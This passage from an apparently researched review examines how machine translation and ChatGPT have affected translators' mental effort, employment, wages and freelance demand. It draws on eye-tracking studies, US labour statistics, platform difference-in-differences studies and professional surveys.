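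That habit did less damage when bad grammar made many errors obvious. In a fluent draft, a translator can find a missing "not" only by checking the source. Zhang and colleagues found that translators spent longer on words that were unlikely in the language of the translation, but not reliably longer on words that were unlikely given the source. This suggests that translators slow down at odd wording but may miss a fluent mistranslation. The inference rests on translation and post-editing data combined. In post-editing alone, neither kind of unlikeliness reliably predicted how long people looked at the translation.

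Wang and colleagues describe the danger as priming, in which an earlier text shapes how a person processes what comes next. A fluent draft speeds up reading and can lower vigilance. The trial by van Tellingen and colleagues provides direct evidence that vigilance fails. Professionals missed more than a third of the planted serious errors without highlights and far fewer with them, yet five of the eight said the highlights made no difference to the errors they noticed. People evidently aren't aware of the errors they miss, so a questionnaire about mental effort won't reveal those errors.

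Low mental effort on an eye-tracking measure may mean either that a good draft saved the translator a lot of searching or that the translator stopped checking the source text. Researchers can tell these apart only if they also test how many errors remain in the finished text, and the average quality scores in most comparisons are too coarse for that.

### From a sentence to a working day

On balance, the measurements support the view that a decent machine draft lowers mental effort per sentence. They don't support the further claim that it makes the working day less tiring, though Huang and Zhou's consensus includes reduced fatigue.

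Much of the evidence measures seconds of gaze or pausing per word. If a machine draft cuts these by 40% and the translator stops after the usual number of words, the working day is shorter. But if the agency also raises the daily quota by 67%, total gaze and pausing time returns to where it was, because 0.6 × 1.67 is about 1. The post-editors in Terribile's agency records worked 66% faster, so raising the quota in line with their speed would cancel a saving of this size. A translator who works a fixed eight hours will spend much the same time looking at text with or without a draft.

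The day might even become harder, because the draft removes the easy work first. If every 1,000 words contain ten passages that need real thought, like the "biweekly" dose, with or without a draft, a translator working from scratch at 300 words an hour meets three of them an hour. A post-editor at 480 words an hour meets nearly five, or 29 in a six-hour day instead of 18, with less typing and looking up in between. A post-editor who could stop at 1,800 words would meet only 18 and finish in under four hours.

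Total gaze time doesn't show whether an hour of post-editing is more or less tiring than an hour of translating. Average pause length is slightly more relevant, and it didn't clearly change in the English–Hindi study. Texts of 85 or 150 words are also too short to tire anyone. A proper test would follow professionals for several full days at real quotas, with fatigue ratings and a count of missed errors in the morning and late in the afternoon.

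## Employment and wage statistics

Employment surveys and job advertisements are cruder than experiments that time translators at work, but they are better for showing how many translators still have work. In the United States, the number of employed translators and interpreters nearly doubled between 2004 and 2011, grew more slowly until 2019 and then fell. It is much harder to tell how much of this was due to machine translation.

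### Google Translate in 695 local labour markets

Two Oxford economists, Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025), made the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of machine translation. National figures mix this effect with those of recessions, immigration and public budgets, so the two economists compared 695 local labour markets in the US after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. The app was the same everywhere, but people used it more in some places than in others. If the app reduces demand for translators, their employment should have grown less where people used it more.

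Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, lists its data as Google searches, job advertisements, wages and the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. Local interest in Google Translate served as the measure of adoption. In simplified form, the comparison is a regression:

gᵢ = α + βmᵢ + γxᵢ + εᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth of translator employment in area i, mᵢ is the growth in the use of Google Translate there, xᵢ represents other characteristics of the area, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the change in employment growth when use rises by one unit. According to the lecture notes, each 1% increase in use lowered the growth of translator employment by 0.7 percentage points.

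A negative β doesn't prove that Google Translate was responsible. People in a town that has lost its translators may turn to the app because nobody is left to hire, which would also produce a negative β. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the use of Google Translate in an area but has no other connection with translators' jobs. The analysis then relies only on the differences in use that the instrument predicts. Researchers must partly assume that there is no other connection, because no test can fully establish it.

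They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat an analysis in cases where the supposed cause should have no effect. For example, if Google Translate appeared to reduce the number of plumbers too, something else about those areas would have to explain the result. Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that the instrument and the placebo regressions both support their finding.

### Jobs that never appeared

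Suppose two towns each had 100 translators in 2010. In the first, employment grows by 20%. In the second, the use of Google Translate rises by 10% more than in the first, so by the study's estimate employment grows by only 13%. The second town ends up with 113 translators, seven fewer than the first but 13 more than in 2010, and it is possible that no translator there lost a job.

Summaries can easily lose the distinction between slower job growth and a fall in employment. The abstract of the economists' own VoxEU column, *Lost in translation* (2025), refers to "a decline in translator employment" in areas that adopted Google Translate more. Frey is more careful in an essay for the German foundation Convoco, where he estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than otherwise expected. Slower growth mostly hurts people who would have entered the occupation,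 such as language graduates who end up doing something else. Translators who already have work may notice only that new clients are harder to find.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 jobs in 2023. Adding the estimated 28,000 that never appeared gives about 106,000, so the shortfall is roughly a quarter of the jobs that might have existed.

But a comparison between places can't directly measure a national total, so the 28,000 figure is best taken as a rough indication of size. The regression would understate the loss if agencies across the country gave translators less work regardless of local interest in Google Translate, and overstate it if clients in towns with heavy use merely moved their orders to translators elsewhere.

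### Wages and bilingual staff

The same research provides limited evidence on wages. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short magazine summary, reports that translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared but recovered as translators moved to complex work that the software couldn't do. If that is right, machine translation affected the number of jobs more than pay up to 2023.

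Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used millions of job advertisements to study jobs outside translation. Where people used machine translation more, employers' demand for foreign-language skills grew more slowly. This held for all five languages studied (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). Frey reports milder effects in IT and engineering, and suggests that technical jobs still need people who can handle subtle conversations in another language.

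This result matters for translators because bilingual receptionists, nurses and sales staff do a lot of informal translation. An employer who stops asking for Spanish may be relying on an app for work that no professional translator ever did. Local use of Google Translate is also a more suitable measure for this outcome than for the others, since the people using the app and the people hiring often work in the same building.

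### What a search for Google Translate measures

The link is weaker for professional translation. wxrks, a company that sells translation software, objects that ordinary people use Google Translate to read web pages, while big buyers of translation use vendors and long-term contracts. The company has an interest in the matter, and it describes the study as one of job advertisements for translators, although the employment data came from a household survey. Its main point is still good. A freelancer in Ohio may work entirely for agencies in New York and Dublin, so Google Translate searches in Ohio have little to do with how much work that freelancer gets.

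Interpreters depend more on local demand than translators do. A clinic that uses an app to talk to patients may hire fewer interpreters. Since the employment figures combine the two occupations, part of the measured effect could come from interpreting, even though Google Translate was much better at text than at speech for most of the period.

Places that adopted Google Translate also differed in other ways. Where immigration was rising, people probably searched for the app more and needed interpreters more, which would hide some of the harm to translators. Where firms were quick to adopt new technology, they may also have been quick to hire cheaper translators abroad through freelance websites, which spread in the same years. That would make the software look more harmful than it was. A good instrumental variable would deal with both problems.

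The technology has also changed since. Google Translate still used phrase tables for about half of the period from 2010 to 2023, and ChatGPT was available only for the last year. The study shows that even mediocre machine translation probably slowed the growth of the occupation, but it contains almost no evidence about language models.

### US employees since 2004

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers is the best series for more recent years. The figures below come from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, the May 2011 edition and, for later years, WageDex's *Interpreters and Translators Salary*, a web page that republishes the Bureau's data. They cover translators and interpreters together and leave out the self-employed.

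| May | Employees | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 | $33,860 |
| 2011 | 47,950 | $44,160 |
| 2015 | 49,650 | $44,190 |
| 2017 | 53,150 | $47,190 |
| 2019 | 58,870 | $51,830 |
| 2020 | 56,920 | $52,330 |
| 2021 | 52,170 | $49,110 |
| 2022 | 52,160 | $53,640 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | $57,090 |
| 2024 | 53,360 | $59,440 |
| 2025 | 52,060 | $60,170 |

The number of employees grew by 9.5% a year from 2004 to 2011 and by less than 1% a year over the next four years. In the June 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Financial Times analysts also found that growth "slowed to a crawl" around 2010, as Google Translate took off. They note that this matches the findings of Llanos-Paredes and Frey.

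Machine translation could explain the timing of the slowdown in job growth, but a deep recession had also just ended. Growth later picked up again, and the number of employees rose by more than 4% a year between 2015 and 2019, while neural machine translation was replacing the weaker phrase-based systems. If better software reliably reduced employment, growth should have slowed further in those years.

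The Financial Times adds that translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and identifies turning points when Google Translate and then language models arrived. The table supports a fall, but not a turning point with language models. The number of employees dropped by 6,700, or 11%, between May 2019 and May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It has hardly changed since. The analysts describe a marked fall over the last five years, but nearly all of the decline since 2020 came in the first year.

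An occupation's share of employment can also fall because employment elsewhere grows. Local figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that translators and interpreters held about 0.37 of every thousand US jobs in May 2021. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives a figure of 0.34. Their share fell by 8% in two years while their number fell by only 1%, because the rest of the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Translators and interpreters missed out on that recovery, but the 20% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs.

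The drop between 2019 and 2021 has several possible causes. The pandemic closed schools, courts and clinics, where many interpreters work. The Bureau also changed its estimation method with the May 2021 figures, and each year's estimate pools three years of responses, which blurs the date of any sudden change. Neural machine translation may also have contributed, but a national series can't separate its effect from the others.

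The small changes since 2021 probably mean nothing. The Bureau gives a standard error of 2.7% for May 2023, so the true number could plausibly have been between 48,800 and 54,300. All the later estimates fall within that range.

### Above the median and below the average

The Financial Times reports that typical wages for translators are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, for the first time. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts translators' median wage at $60,170 in May 2025, 18% above the $50,980 median for all occupations. The newspaper probably compared translators with the mean, which high earners pull well above the median. Translators still earn more than most US employees, but the gap is shrinking.

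The median pay of translators and interpreters rose by 16.1% from 2019 to 2025. According to WageDex, the typical occupation gained 24.5% over the same period. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter, so translators' and interpreters' median salary bought around 7% less in 2025 than in 2019.

Pay had stagnated before, with the median almost the same in 2015 as in 2011, but it then rose by 17% over the next four years. This roughly fits the dip and recovery in Mindplex's summary, though the recovery didn't last. Year-to-year changes are less informative. The median fell by more than $3,000 in 2021 and rose by more than $4,500 in 2022. Few people's salaries change like that, which suggests a change in who was employed or how the Bureau estimated pay.

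Since 2019, both employment and relative pay have fallen for US translators and interpreters. This fits poorly with Autor and Thompson's model, in which employment and pay move in opposite directions. A fall in demand would explain it better than a change in the expertise the job requires, although inflation and tight school and hospital budgets could also have held back pay.

### Freelancers, hours and interpreters

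The survey of employers does not cover freelancers, the people most exposed to changes in the market. When an agency cuts a freelancer's rate per word by half or stops sending work, neither the number of employees nor their median pay changes.

The Bureau's broader count, which it uses for its projections, includes the self-employed. Slator reported that they held 32% of the 78,300 jobs in 2023, or about 25,000. In 2025 they held 28% of 73,900, or about 20,700. That leaves about 53,200 employees in both years. Nearly all of the decline of 4,400 jobs was therefore among the self-employed, whose number fell by about a sixth.

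This is the clearest sign in official US figures of a decline since language models became widely available. One would expect a decline to appear first among freelancers, because clients can stop using them without dismissing anyone. But the evidence is not strong. The Bureau takes its self-employment figures from a household survey that reaches very few translators, so the estimates can fluctuate. Some freelancers may also have taken salaried jobs. Data from freelance websites cover the same group in more detail.

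Falling hours are even harder to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that part-time work is common among translators and interpreters, but its employment figures count a job the same way whether it takes five hours a week or forty. The annual pay figures don't show reduced hours either, because the Bureau usually calculates them by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. At the median of $28.93 an hour, a full-time employee whose hours fall by half earns about $30,100 a year but still appears in the statistics at $60,170.

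Interpreters may also make up much of the employee count. In May 2023, schools employed 10,270 people in the combined occupation and general hospitals employed 4,520, together 29% of the total. Most of them probably interpret for pupils, parents and patients. The industry group that includes language service companies employed 18,150, and those companies also employ interpreters, many of them on telephone and video lines.

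Industry figures are evidently too rough a guide to what has happened to translators as distinct from interpreters. Between 2021 and 2023, the industry group that includes the agencies lost 2,340 employees in the two occupations while schools gained 560, as one would expect if software were replacing translators but not interpreters. In the broader count, however, the pattern then reversed. The share of all jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, the wider sector to which agencies belong, rose from 26% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, while education's share fell from 18% to 15%.

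### Nearly seven million translation workers in China

Fan (樊, 2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, an article for the news service of the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, head of the graduate school of translation at Beijing International Studies University. Peng put the number of people working in translation in China at about 6.867 million, growing by 0.9% a year. Yet the industry's output shrank in 2025, according to an annual industry report Peng cited.

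These figures are clearly based on a much wider definition than the American ones, since a rise of 0.9% is about 61,000 people, more than all the translators and interpreters on US payrolls. The count probably includes many people who translate only occasionally, who can still be counted after losing most of their paid work.

If the two Chinese figures cover roughly the same people, more workers are sharing less revenue. Peng warned against too much pessimism, because the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Total spending on translation in China may therefore not have fallen, but the uncounted revenue goes to companies that need fewer translators. Peng also said that Chinese firms deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs using technology alone and about 40% as post-edited machine translation, which leaves roughly 30% for people working in other ways.

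### Job advertisements in ten countries

Job advertisements can show a change in demand sooner than employment figures, because employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The OECD working paper *Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023) tracked online vacancies for translators and interpreters from 2015 to 2019, as neural machine translation spread. It covered Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden.

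Demand was roughly constant. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023), an account by the company that supplied the data, reports that vacancies fell considerably in the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2017 and then levelled off. They grew noticeably in the United States and Canada between 2018 and 2019. Among the four continental European countries, only Sweden had fewer vacancies in 2019 than in 2015.

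Marques concludes that machines had not replaced people in these years. That is true of the number of advertisements, but the number might have been higher without machine translation, and the working paper has no comparison group to test this. Its results are therefore compatible with the slower growth that Llanos-Paredes and Frey found. The advertisements are also mostly for salaried posts, and an agency that needs a freelancer to translate a manual doesn't usually advertise.

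In the English-speaking countries, employers listed an average of eight skills per vacancy in 2015 and twelve in 2019. By 2019, over 4.5% of these vacancies listed editing or post-editing, and about one in ten listed a core AI skill. In the European countries, the share listing AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6%. Employers apparently wanted people with more skills, though the longer lists may also reflect a fashion in writing advertisements.

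The OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023), a chapter that summarises the working paper, reports that US employment of translators and interpreters almost tripled in twenty years, from around 20,000 in 2001 to more than 50,000 in 2021. That is correct, but by 2021 employment had already been falling for two years. The chapter also reports growing concern that a shift towards post-editing could lower wages, an effect that the vacancy counts can't measure.

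### The months before ChatGPT

Comparing translators' jobs before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can mislead about its effect. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) show why in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used monthly records of US unemployment benefit claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each major group of occupations. The risk is usually lower in groups with high exposure to language models, such as computing, than in groups with low exposure, such as construction.

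That advantage began to shrink early in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The timing matches a rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their statistical model, highly exposed jobs seemed to suffer a large and statistically significant setback after ChatGPT. The setback was no longer statistically significant once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed jobs differently.

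Career histories from millions of LinkedIn profiles show a similar pattern. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and for the classes of 2021 and 2022 the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. Frank and colleagues also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that the relative decline in job advertisements for exposed occupations also began before the release.

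Some evidence does link AI to lower employment. Frank and colleagues discuss a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the eBay study, and others. It found that by mid-2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for interest rates, but shrank when they accounted for education.

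None of these studies isolates translators. The benefit records use only 22 broad occupational groups, and translators are in the same one as designers, athletes and journalists. Most self-employed people can't claim ordinary unemployment benefit, so freelancers who run out of work usually don't appear in the records.

For most office workers, job market trouble that began before ChatGPT is a reason to look for causes other than AI, because no earlier AI tool could have affected so many kinds of job. Translators, however, had been competing with neural machine translation for about six years when ChatGPT was released. Machine translation could therefore have caused the fall in US employees between 2019 and 2021, which came too early for ChatGPT to be the cause.

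## Evidence from online freelance platforms

Online platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer show freelancers' work in more detail than official statistics do, because they record the price and dates of every job. Most contracts are short, so a client who tries ChatGPT instead of a translator does not post the next job, and researchers can see the change within months.

Demand on a freelance platform rises and falls for many reasons, so researchers can't isolate ChatGPT's effect by counting translators' jobs before and after its release. Instead they use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among translators with the change in a group that the technology should not have affected. Suppose 100 translators got 50 jobs a month before ChatGPT and 44 afterwards, while 100 photographers got 40 before and 42 afterwards. If translators would otherwise have gained two jobs, as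 the photographers did, they would have had 52. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of eight jobs a month, or about 15%.

The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the new technology. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before it arrived, but not whether they would have stayed parallel afterwards.

### Neural Google Translate, then ChatGPT

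Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, in *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, used difference-in-differences to study the effects of two events on one large platform. They studied Google's switch to neural machine translation using transactions from 2016 and 2017, and the arrival of ChatGPT using transactions from 2022 and 2023. They separated regular translation from transcreation, in which the translator creatively adapts a text, such as an advertising slogan, to another culture.

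Neural Google Translate reduced demand for regular translation by what Yilmaz and colleagues call economically meaningful amounts, but had no detectable effect on demand for transcreation. ChatGPT reduced demand for both by substantially more, so moving into creative work no longer protected translators from falling demand.

An earlier version of the research, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, reports that Google's switch to neural translation reduced transactions for individual translators and for the market as a whole. In the same years, advertisements for mostly salaried translators in ten countries held roughly steady, so neural engines seem to have affected freelancers first. The earlier version tested ChatGPT only on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and found that it too affected analytical tasks more than cultural or emotional ones. That difference largely disappeared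 once the researchers had data on actual translation jobs.

### How much work translators lost

Several other teams estimated the size of the fall after ChatGPT. Qiao, Rui and Xiong followed individual freelancers on a platform that serves more than 180 countries (*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, 2026). Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues counted more than three million job postings on a platform that asked to remain anonymous (*Winners and losers of generative AI*, 2025). Siddiq and Zhang have the most recent data, from 2.26 million contracts on Upwork (*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, 2026).

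| Study | Period | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | May 2022 to October 2023 | Construction designers | Translation jobs per freelancer −9.0%, earnings from them −29.7% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | January 2021 to September 2023 | Skills for which ChatGPT was of little help | Postings for Western European translation −23% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | January 2021 to March 2026 | Freelancers in unexposed categories | Contracts per freelancer −7.0% in the most exposed categories, −9.6% in the last year |

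Siddiq and Zhang's estimate is less specific to translation than the other two. They gave each of 102 job categories an exposure score, based on the work of Eloundou and colleagues, and fitted a straight line through all of them. The 7% is the line's prediction for translation services, which had the highest score, rather than a separate measurement.

The percentages per freelancer probably understate the loss of work. Freelancers have no contracts in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Siddiq and Zhang analyse the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. A freelancer who goes from one contract to none loses all their work, but one plus the number of contracts only halves, from two to one. Qiao and colleagues also kept months without work in their analysis, so they must have made a similar adjustment. The translators on their platform averaged 0.43 translation jobs a month.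 If the 9% is a fall in one plus that number, it means about 0.13 fewer jobs a month, or 30% of the average. That is close to the estimated fall in earnings, though the earnings figure also depends on how the researchers treated months with no income.

### Were construction designers a good comparison?

The figures for individual translators come from the 2023 working paper by Qiao and colleagues. They matched translators with construction designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs, leaving a sample of 2,276 people. The gap in jobs between the two groups widened from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% that autumn. When the researchers built the comparison group with another statistical method, the falls were smaller, about 5% for jobs and 15% for earnings.

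Web developers accepted 6.4% more jobs after ChatGPT's release and earned 66.5% more from them, again compared with construction designers. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT making developers more productive without being able to finish a whole project on its own.

They repeated the comparison for eleven other markets, and one result casts doubt on it. Photographers' jobs rose by 24% and their earnings by 177% relative to construction designers'. Photography has an exposure score of only 0.02 in Siddiq and Zhang's data, and a text chatbot is unlikely to have nearly tripled photographers' earnings. More likely, construction designers were losing work for some other reason, perhaps because higher interest rates had slowed building. In that case, web developers gained less than the study suggests and translators lost more. Measured against photographers, translators' jobs would be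 down by about 27% instead of 9%, although the matched samples aren't strictly comparable.

That would bring the result close to that of Teutloff and colleagues, who used a much broader comparison group. They sorted postings into 116 groups of skills and labelled each group with the help of GPT-4o. In 12 groups, mostly writing and translation, they judged that a non-expert with ChatGPT could produce work of similar quality. The comparison group was the 45 groups in which ChatGPT offered little help. Some of these involved graphic design, which image generators had probably affected, but leaving those out hardly changed the results. As a further check, they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in May 2022 and found no effect.

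Translation postings for Western European languages fell by 23% relative to the comparison group, but postings in that group rose by 17% after ChatGPT's release. This implies that the translation postings fell by only about 10% in absolute terms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give a range of 20 to 50% for writing and translation together, which may overstate the fall in translation because the largest falls were in writing. Postings for "About us" pages, for example, fell by 59% relative to the comparison group.

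### Help first, harm later

Qiao and colleagues offer a theory of why the same chatbot could help web developers and harm translators. In their model, AI makes workers in an occupation better off until its performance passes a certain level, which they call the inflection point, and worse off after that. Different occupations reach this point at different times.

Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. A job that costs a freelancer *c* in time and effort without AI costs (1 − *a*)*c* with it. But as AI improves, more clients use it directly, so the market for freelancers, *S*(*a*), shrinks. If *n* freelancers compete, and *b* measures how fast the price falls as they offer more work, each does this amount:

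q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [b(n + 1)]

AI affects only the first bracket. In an invented case where *c* is 40 and *S*(*a*) is 100 − 40*a*², the bracket is 60 without AI, 70 when AI can do half the tasks, and about 66 when it can do 80%. Freelancers gain from an improvement in AI as long as the effort it saves them outweighs the demand they lose, which in this case is true until AI can do half the tasks.

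The prediction that AI helps freelancers before it harms them rests on the assumption that clients switch to AI slowly at first and then faster. Qiao and colleagues tested this by estimating the effects of ChatGPT's first version and of GPT-4, released in March 2023, separately. Translators lost about 7% of their jobs after the first and a further 2.5% after the second, though the second fall is only weakly significant. None of the 13 markets went from harm to help, which is consistent with the prediction. But the first version harmed only three markets (translation, writing, and language tutoring with interpreting), so only those three could have contradicted it. If construction designers were a poor comparison group, some of the apparent gains in the other ten markets may not be real.

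For translators, the evidence for the harmful phase is much stronger than the evidence for the helpful one. Yilmaz and colleagues found that demand for regular translation was already falling in 2016 and 2017, so any helpful phase must have ended by then, while most machine translation was still phrase-based. No platform study covers that earlier period. Transcreation fits the theory somewhat better, because neural machine translation did not reduce demand for it but ChatGPT later did. This suggests that the threshold varies by kind of text rather than being the same for the whole occupation.

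The theory also predicts that further improvements in AI will do more damage. Siddiq and Zhang's larger estimate for the year to March 2026 is consistent with that, but the estimate would also have grown if AI had stopped improving and clients were still adopting it.

### Experience was little protection

Qiao and colleagues found that translators with an above-average number of past jobs accepted about 14% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 4% fewer for the others. They suggest that experience may no longer give translators much of an advantage, or that experienced translators anticipated the change and chose to leave.

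Part of the difference may come from measuring "one plus jobs". If everyone loses 30% of their jobs, this measure falls by 20% for a translator who averaged two a month, but by only 5% for one who averaged 0.2. Still, other research points the same way. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, with worse results for experienced workers. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, an article on the same research, each additional 1% of past earnings was associated with a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, which would imply that someone who had earned twice as much as a colleague lost most of their income.

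Teutloff and colleagues found that, in the 12 groups of skills that ChatGPT could replace, postings seeking novices fell by 17%, those seeking intermediate freelancers by 24% and those seeking veterans by 26%, but these differences could be due to chance.

Siddiq and Zhang's results help explain why a good record might count for less. They measured how much each part of a freelancer's profile helped predict their number of contracts. In the most exposed categories, the contribution of self-descriptions, qualifications and reputation fell by 7.8% in total relative to unexposed categories, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. Some decline was inevitable because the contributions add up to predicted demand, which was falling, but the rise for price was not. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. This is what Autor and Thompson's model would predict if AI had taken over expert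 tasks, but it is in tension with Nimdzi Insights' report of higher premiums for experienced specialists. Both could be right if the premiums go to people who audit AI output for large companies, which rarely post $300 jobs on Upwork.

### Languages and length of contract

Teutloff and colleagues found that demand held up better for Arabic and Hebrew than for Western European languages, and they note that language models performed better in Western languages. But postings for Spanish translation and localisation did not fall significantly, even though models handle Spanish very well. They suggest that localisation requires a better sense of nuance, but caution against drawing strong conclusions from any single group of skills. The models of 2023 were also much weaker in less common languages than current models are.

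Contract length made a clearer difference. Across all the skills that ChatGPT could replace, postings for jobs of up to three weeks fell by 25%. Postings for longer jobs fell by an estimated 6 to 13%, but none of these declines was statistically significant. A client can paste one short text into a chatbot, but a project of several months usually still needs someone to handle coordination, questions and revisions.

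The number of applicants per posting rose by 22% relative to the comparison group, almost entirely because there were fewer jobs to apply for. Clients may well have started to offer less, too. Teutloff and colleagues estimate a 12% fall in clients' budgets, which narrowly misses statistical significance, though they conclude that budgets didn't change.

### Where the translators went

None of these studies tracks translators who move into other work. Many already did other work before ChatGPT's release, and only 64.5% of the jobs that translators accepted in Qiao and colleagues' data were translation jobs. That share fell by 5.7 percentage points after the release, but the researchers counted it as zero in any month without a translation job, so the fall could reflect idle months as easily as a move into other services.

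*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Yiu and others, which found that after generative AI arrived, freelancers bid on fewer jobs, applied for different kinds of job and in some cases left the platform. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports a sharp increase in the number of freelancers bidding for software and data work, especially from abroad. Established freelancers in those fields then bid for proportionally fewer contracts worth over $1,000. A translator who retrained as a data analyst would therefore have faced more competition for work.

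Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) is more optimistic. It acknowledges that AI has replaced lower-value writing and translation work, but calls the effect "limited and transitional" and says freelancers are moving up to more complex work. Its evidence includes 268% growth in AI-related jobs in fields such as design, marketing and translation, but Upwork gives no starting number and doesn't say how many of the jobs went to translators. Upwork also has an interest in persuading freelancers to stay.

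*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares demand in the first halves of 2025 and 2026 and describes clients who want freelancers to use AI as one part of a broader project. This might favour a translator who can deliver a complete localised website over one who delivers only the text.

### Small jobs and absent clients

Few of the translators in these studies seem to have made a living on the platforms. In Qiao and colleagues' data, the average translator earned $112 a month from translation. The average translation job paid $320, compared with $2,226 for a web development job. A translator with steady agency work might take one platform job a year. Clients who buy small, cheap translations from strangers are probably the most willing to try a free chatbot, so a drug company's demand for translated leaflets may have fallen much less.

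Siddiq and Zhang's sample could bias their result in the other direction. It includes only freelancers who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026, so it excludes anyone who closed their account. If translators did so more often than other freelancers, the true loss is larger than the estimate.

Postings on a platform can also fall without translators losing work, because a client who likes a translator's work may hire that person directly next time. Clients have always done this, however, so it could explain the results only if it became more common just after ChatGPT's release, and particularly in translation. The number of applications also fell much less than the number of postings, which would be surprising if the same translators had found plenty of work elsewhere.

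## What translators report about work, pay and conditions

The platform data mostly miss translators who earn their living from agencies and direct clients, but professional associations and universities can survey them. Surveys can also cover things that job counts don't record, such as what post-editing pays and whether people still enjoy translating. But the answers are opinions and estimates, and they come only from people who chose to reply.

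### Who replies

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to answer 40 questions in November and December 2025. About 500 people started the questionnaire, and 175 finished it. Nearly half of those who answered questions about themselves had more than 20 years' experience, and only four had two years or less.

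Surveys about AI may exaggerate the damage to translators, because those who are losing clients have more reason to spend 40 minutes answering questions than those who are busy. They may also understate it, because people who leave the profession usually drop off the mailing lists. The number of freelancers who answered the annual European Language Industry Survey fell from 919 in 2024 to 654 in 2025. In *Lost in compensation*, a study of freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, Girletti and Lefer (2025) suspect that the survey missed some of the least satisfied. If translators who do badly leave first, average satisfaction among the rest can rise even as the market gets worse.

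It is hard to tell which of these biases is larger, so comparisons within one survey, such as between what the same people earn from translation and from post-editing, are more reliable than the headline percentages.

### Lost work and its causes

The most quoted percentages come from a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British association whose members include literary translators. The survey went to 12,500 members and other authors and received around 800 replies, according to Barone, in *Society of Authors*. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. Smaller shares of illustrators reported these effects, 26% and 37% respectively, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*. About 8% of translators said they had used generative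 AI because a publisher or other client asked them to.

Only about one in sixteen of those surveyed replied, and only some of them were translators. The survey is also nearly three years old, and models were much weaker then. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* reports that the Society still relied on the results when it started a campaign for human translators in June 2025. By then, the more striking figure was perhaps the 77% who had expected AI to reduce their future income.

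In later surveys, other translators also reported losing work. In August and September 2024, Akiko Sakamoto and colleagues surveyed 381 members of the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI). In their written comments, 78 mentioned having too little work, and many blamed AI, according to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026). In Quebec, Bowker and Rodrigues found that translators commonly reported losing work or clients to AI, and that some clients now insist on AI tools.

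Translators can't easily know why they have lost work, because clients who stop sending texts rarely explain. Unlike the platform studies, the surveys have no comparison group. The reasons translators give can also depend on the question they are asked. Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026), in *Love's labour's found?*, surveyed members of two British associations in October 2023 and analysed the 216 replies from UK residents. Asked about satisfaction with their income, 71 people gave negative explanations. Of these, 33 cited a declining market or less work, 15 blamed agencies' practices and pressure on prices, and five mentioned Brexit, the pandemic or the cost of living. Only five answers to the question mentioned technology.

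Yet the same translators repeatedly mentioned technology when they wrote about their prospects. One said that their workload had plummeted as a direct consequence of neural machine translation. A "declining market" and "AI" may therefore describe the same loss. But if the Society of Authors had asked translators whether they had less work, without naming a cause, some might have blamed publishers' budgets instead.

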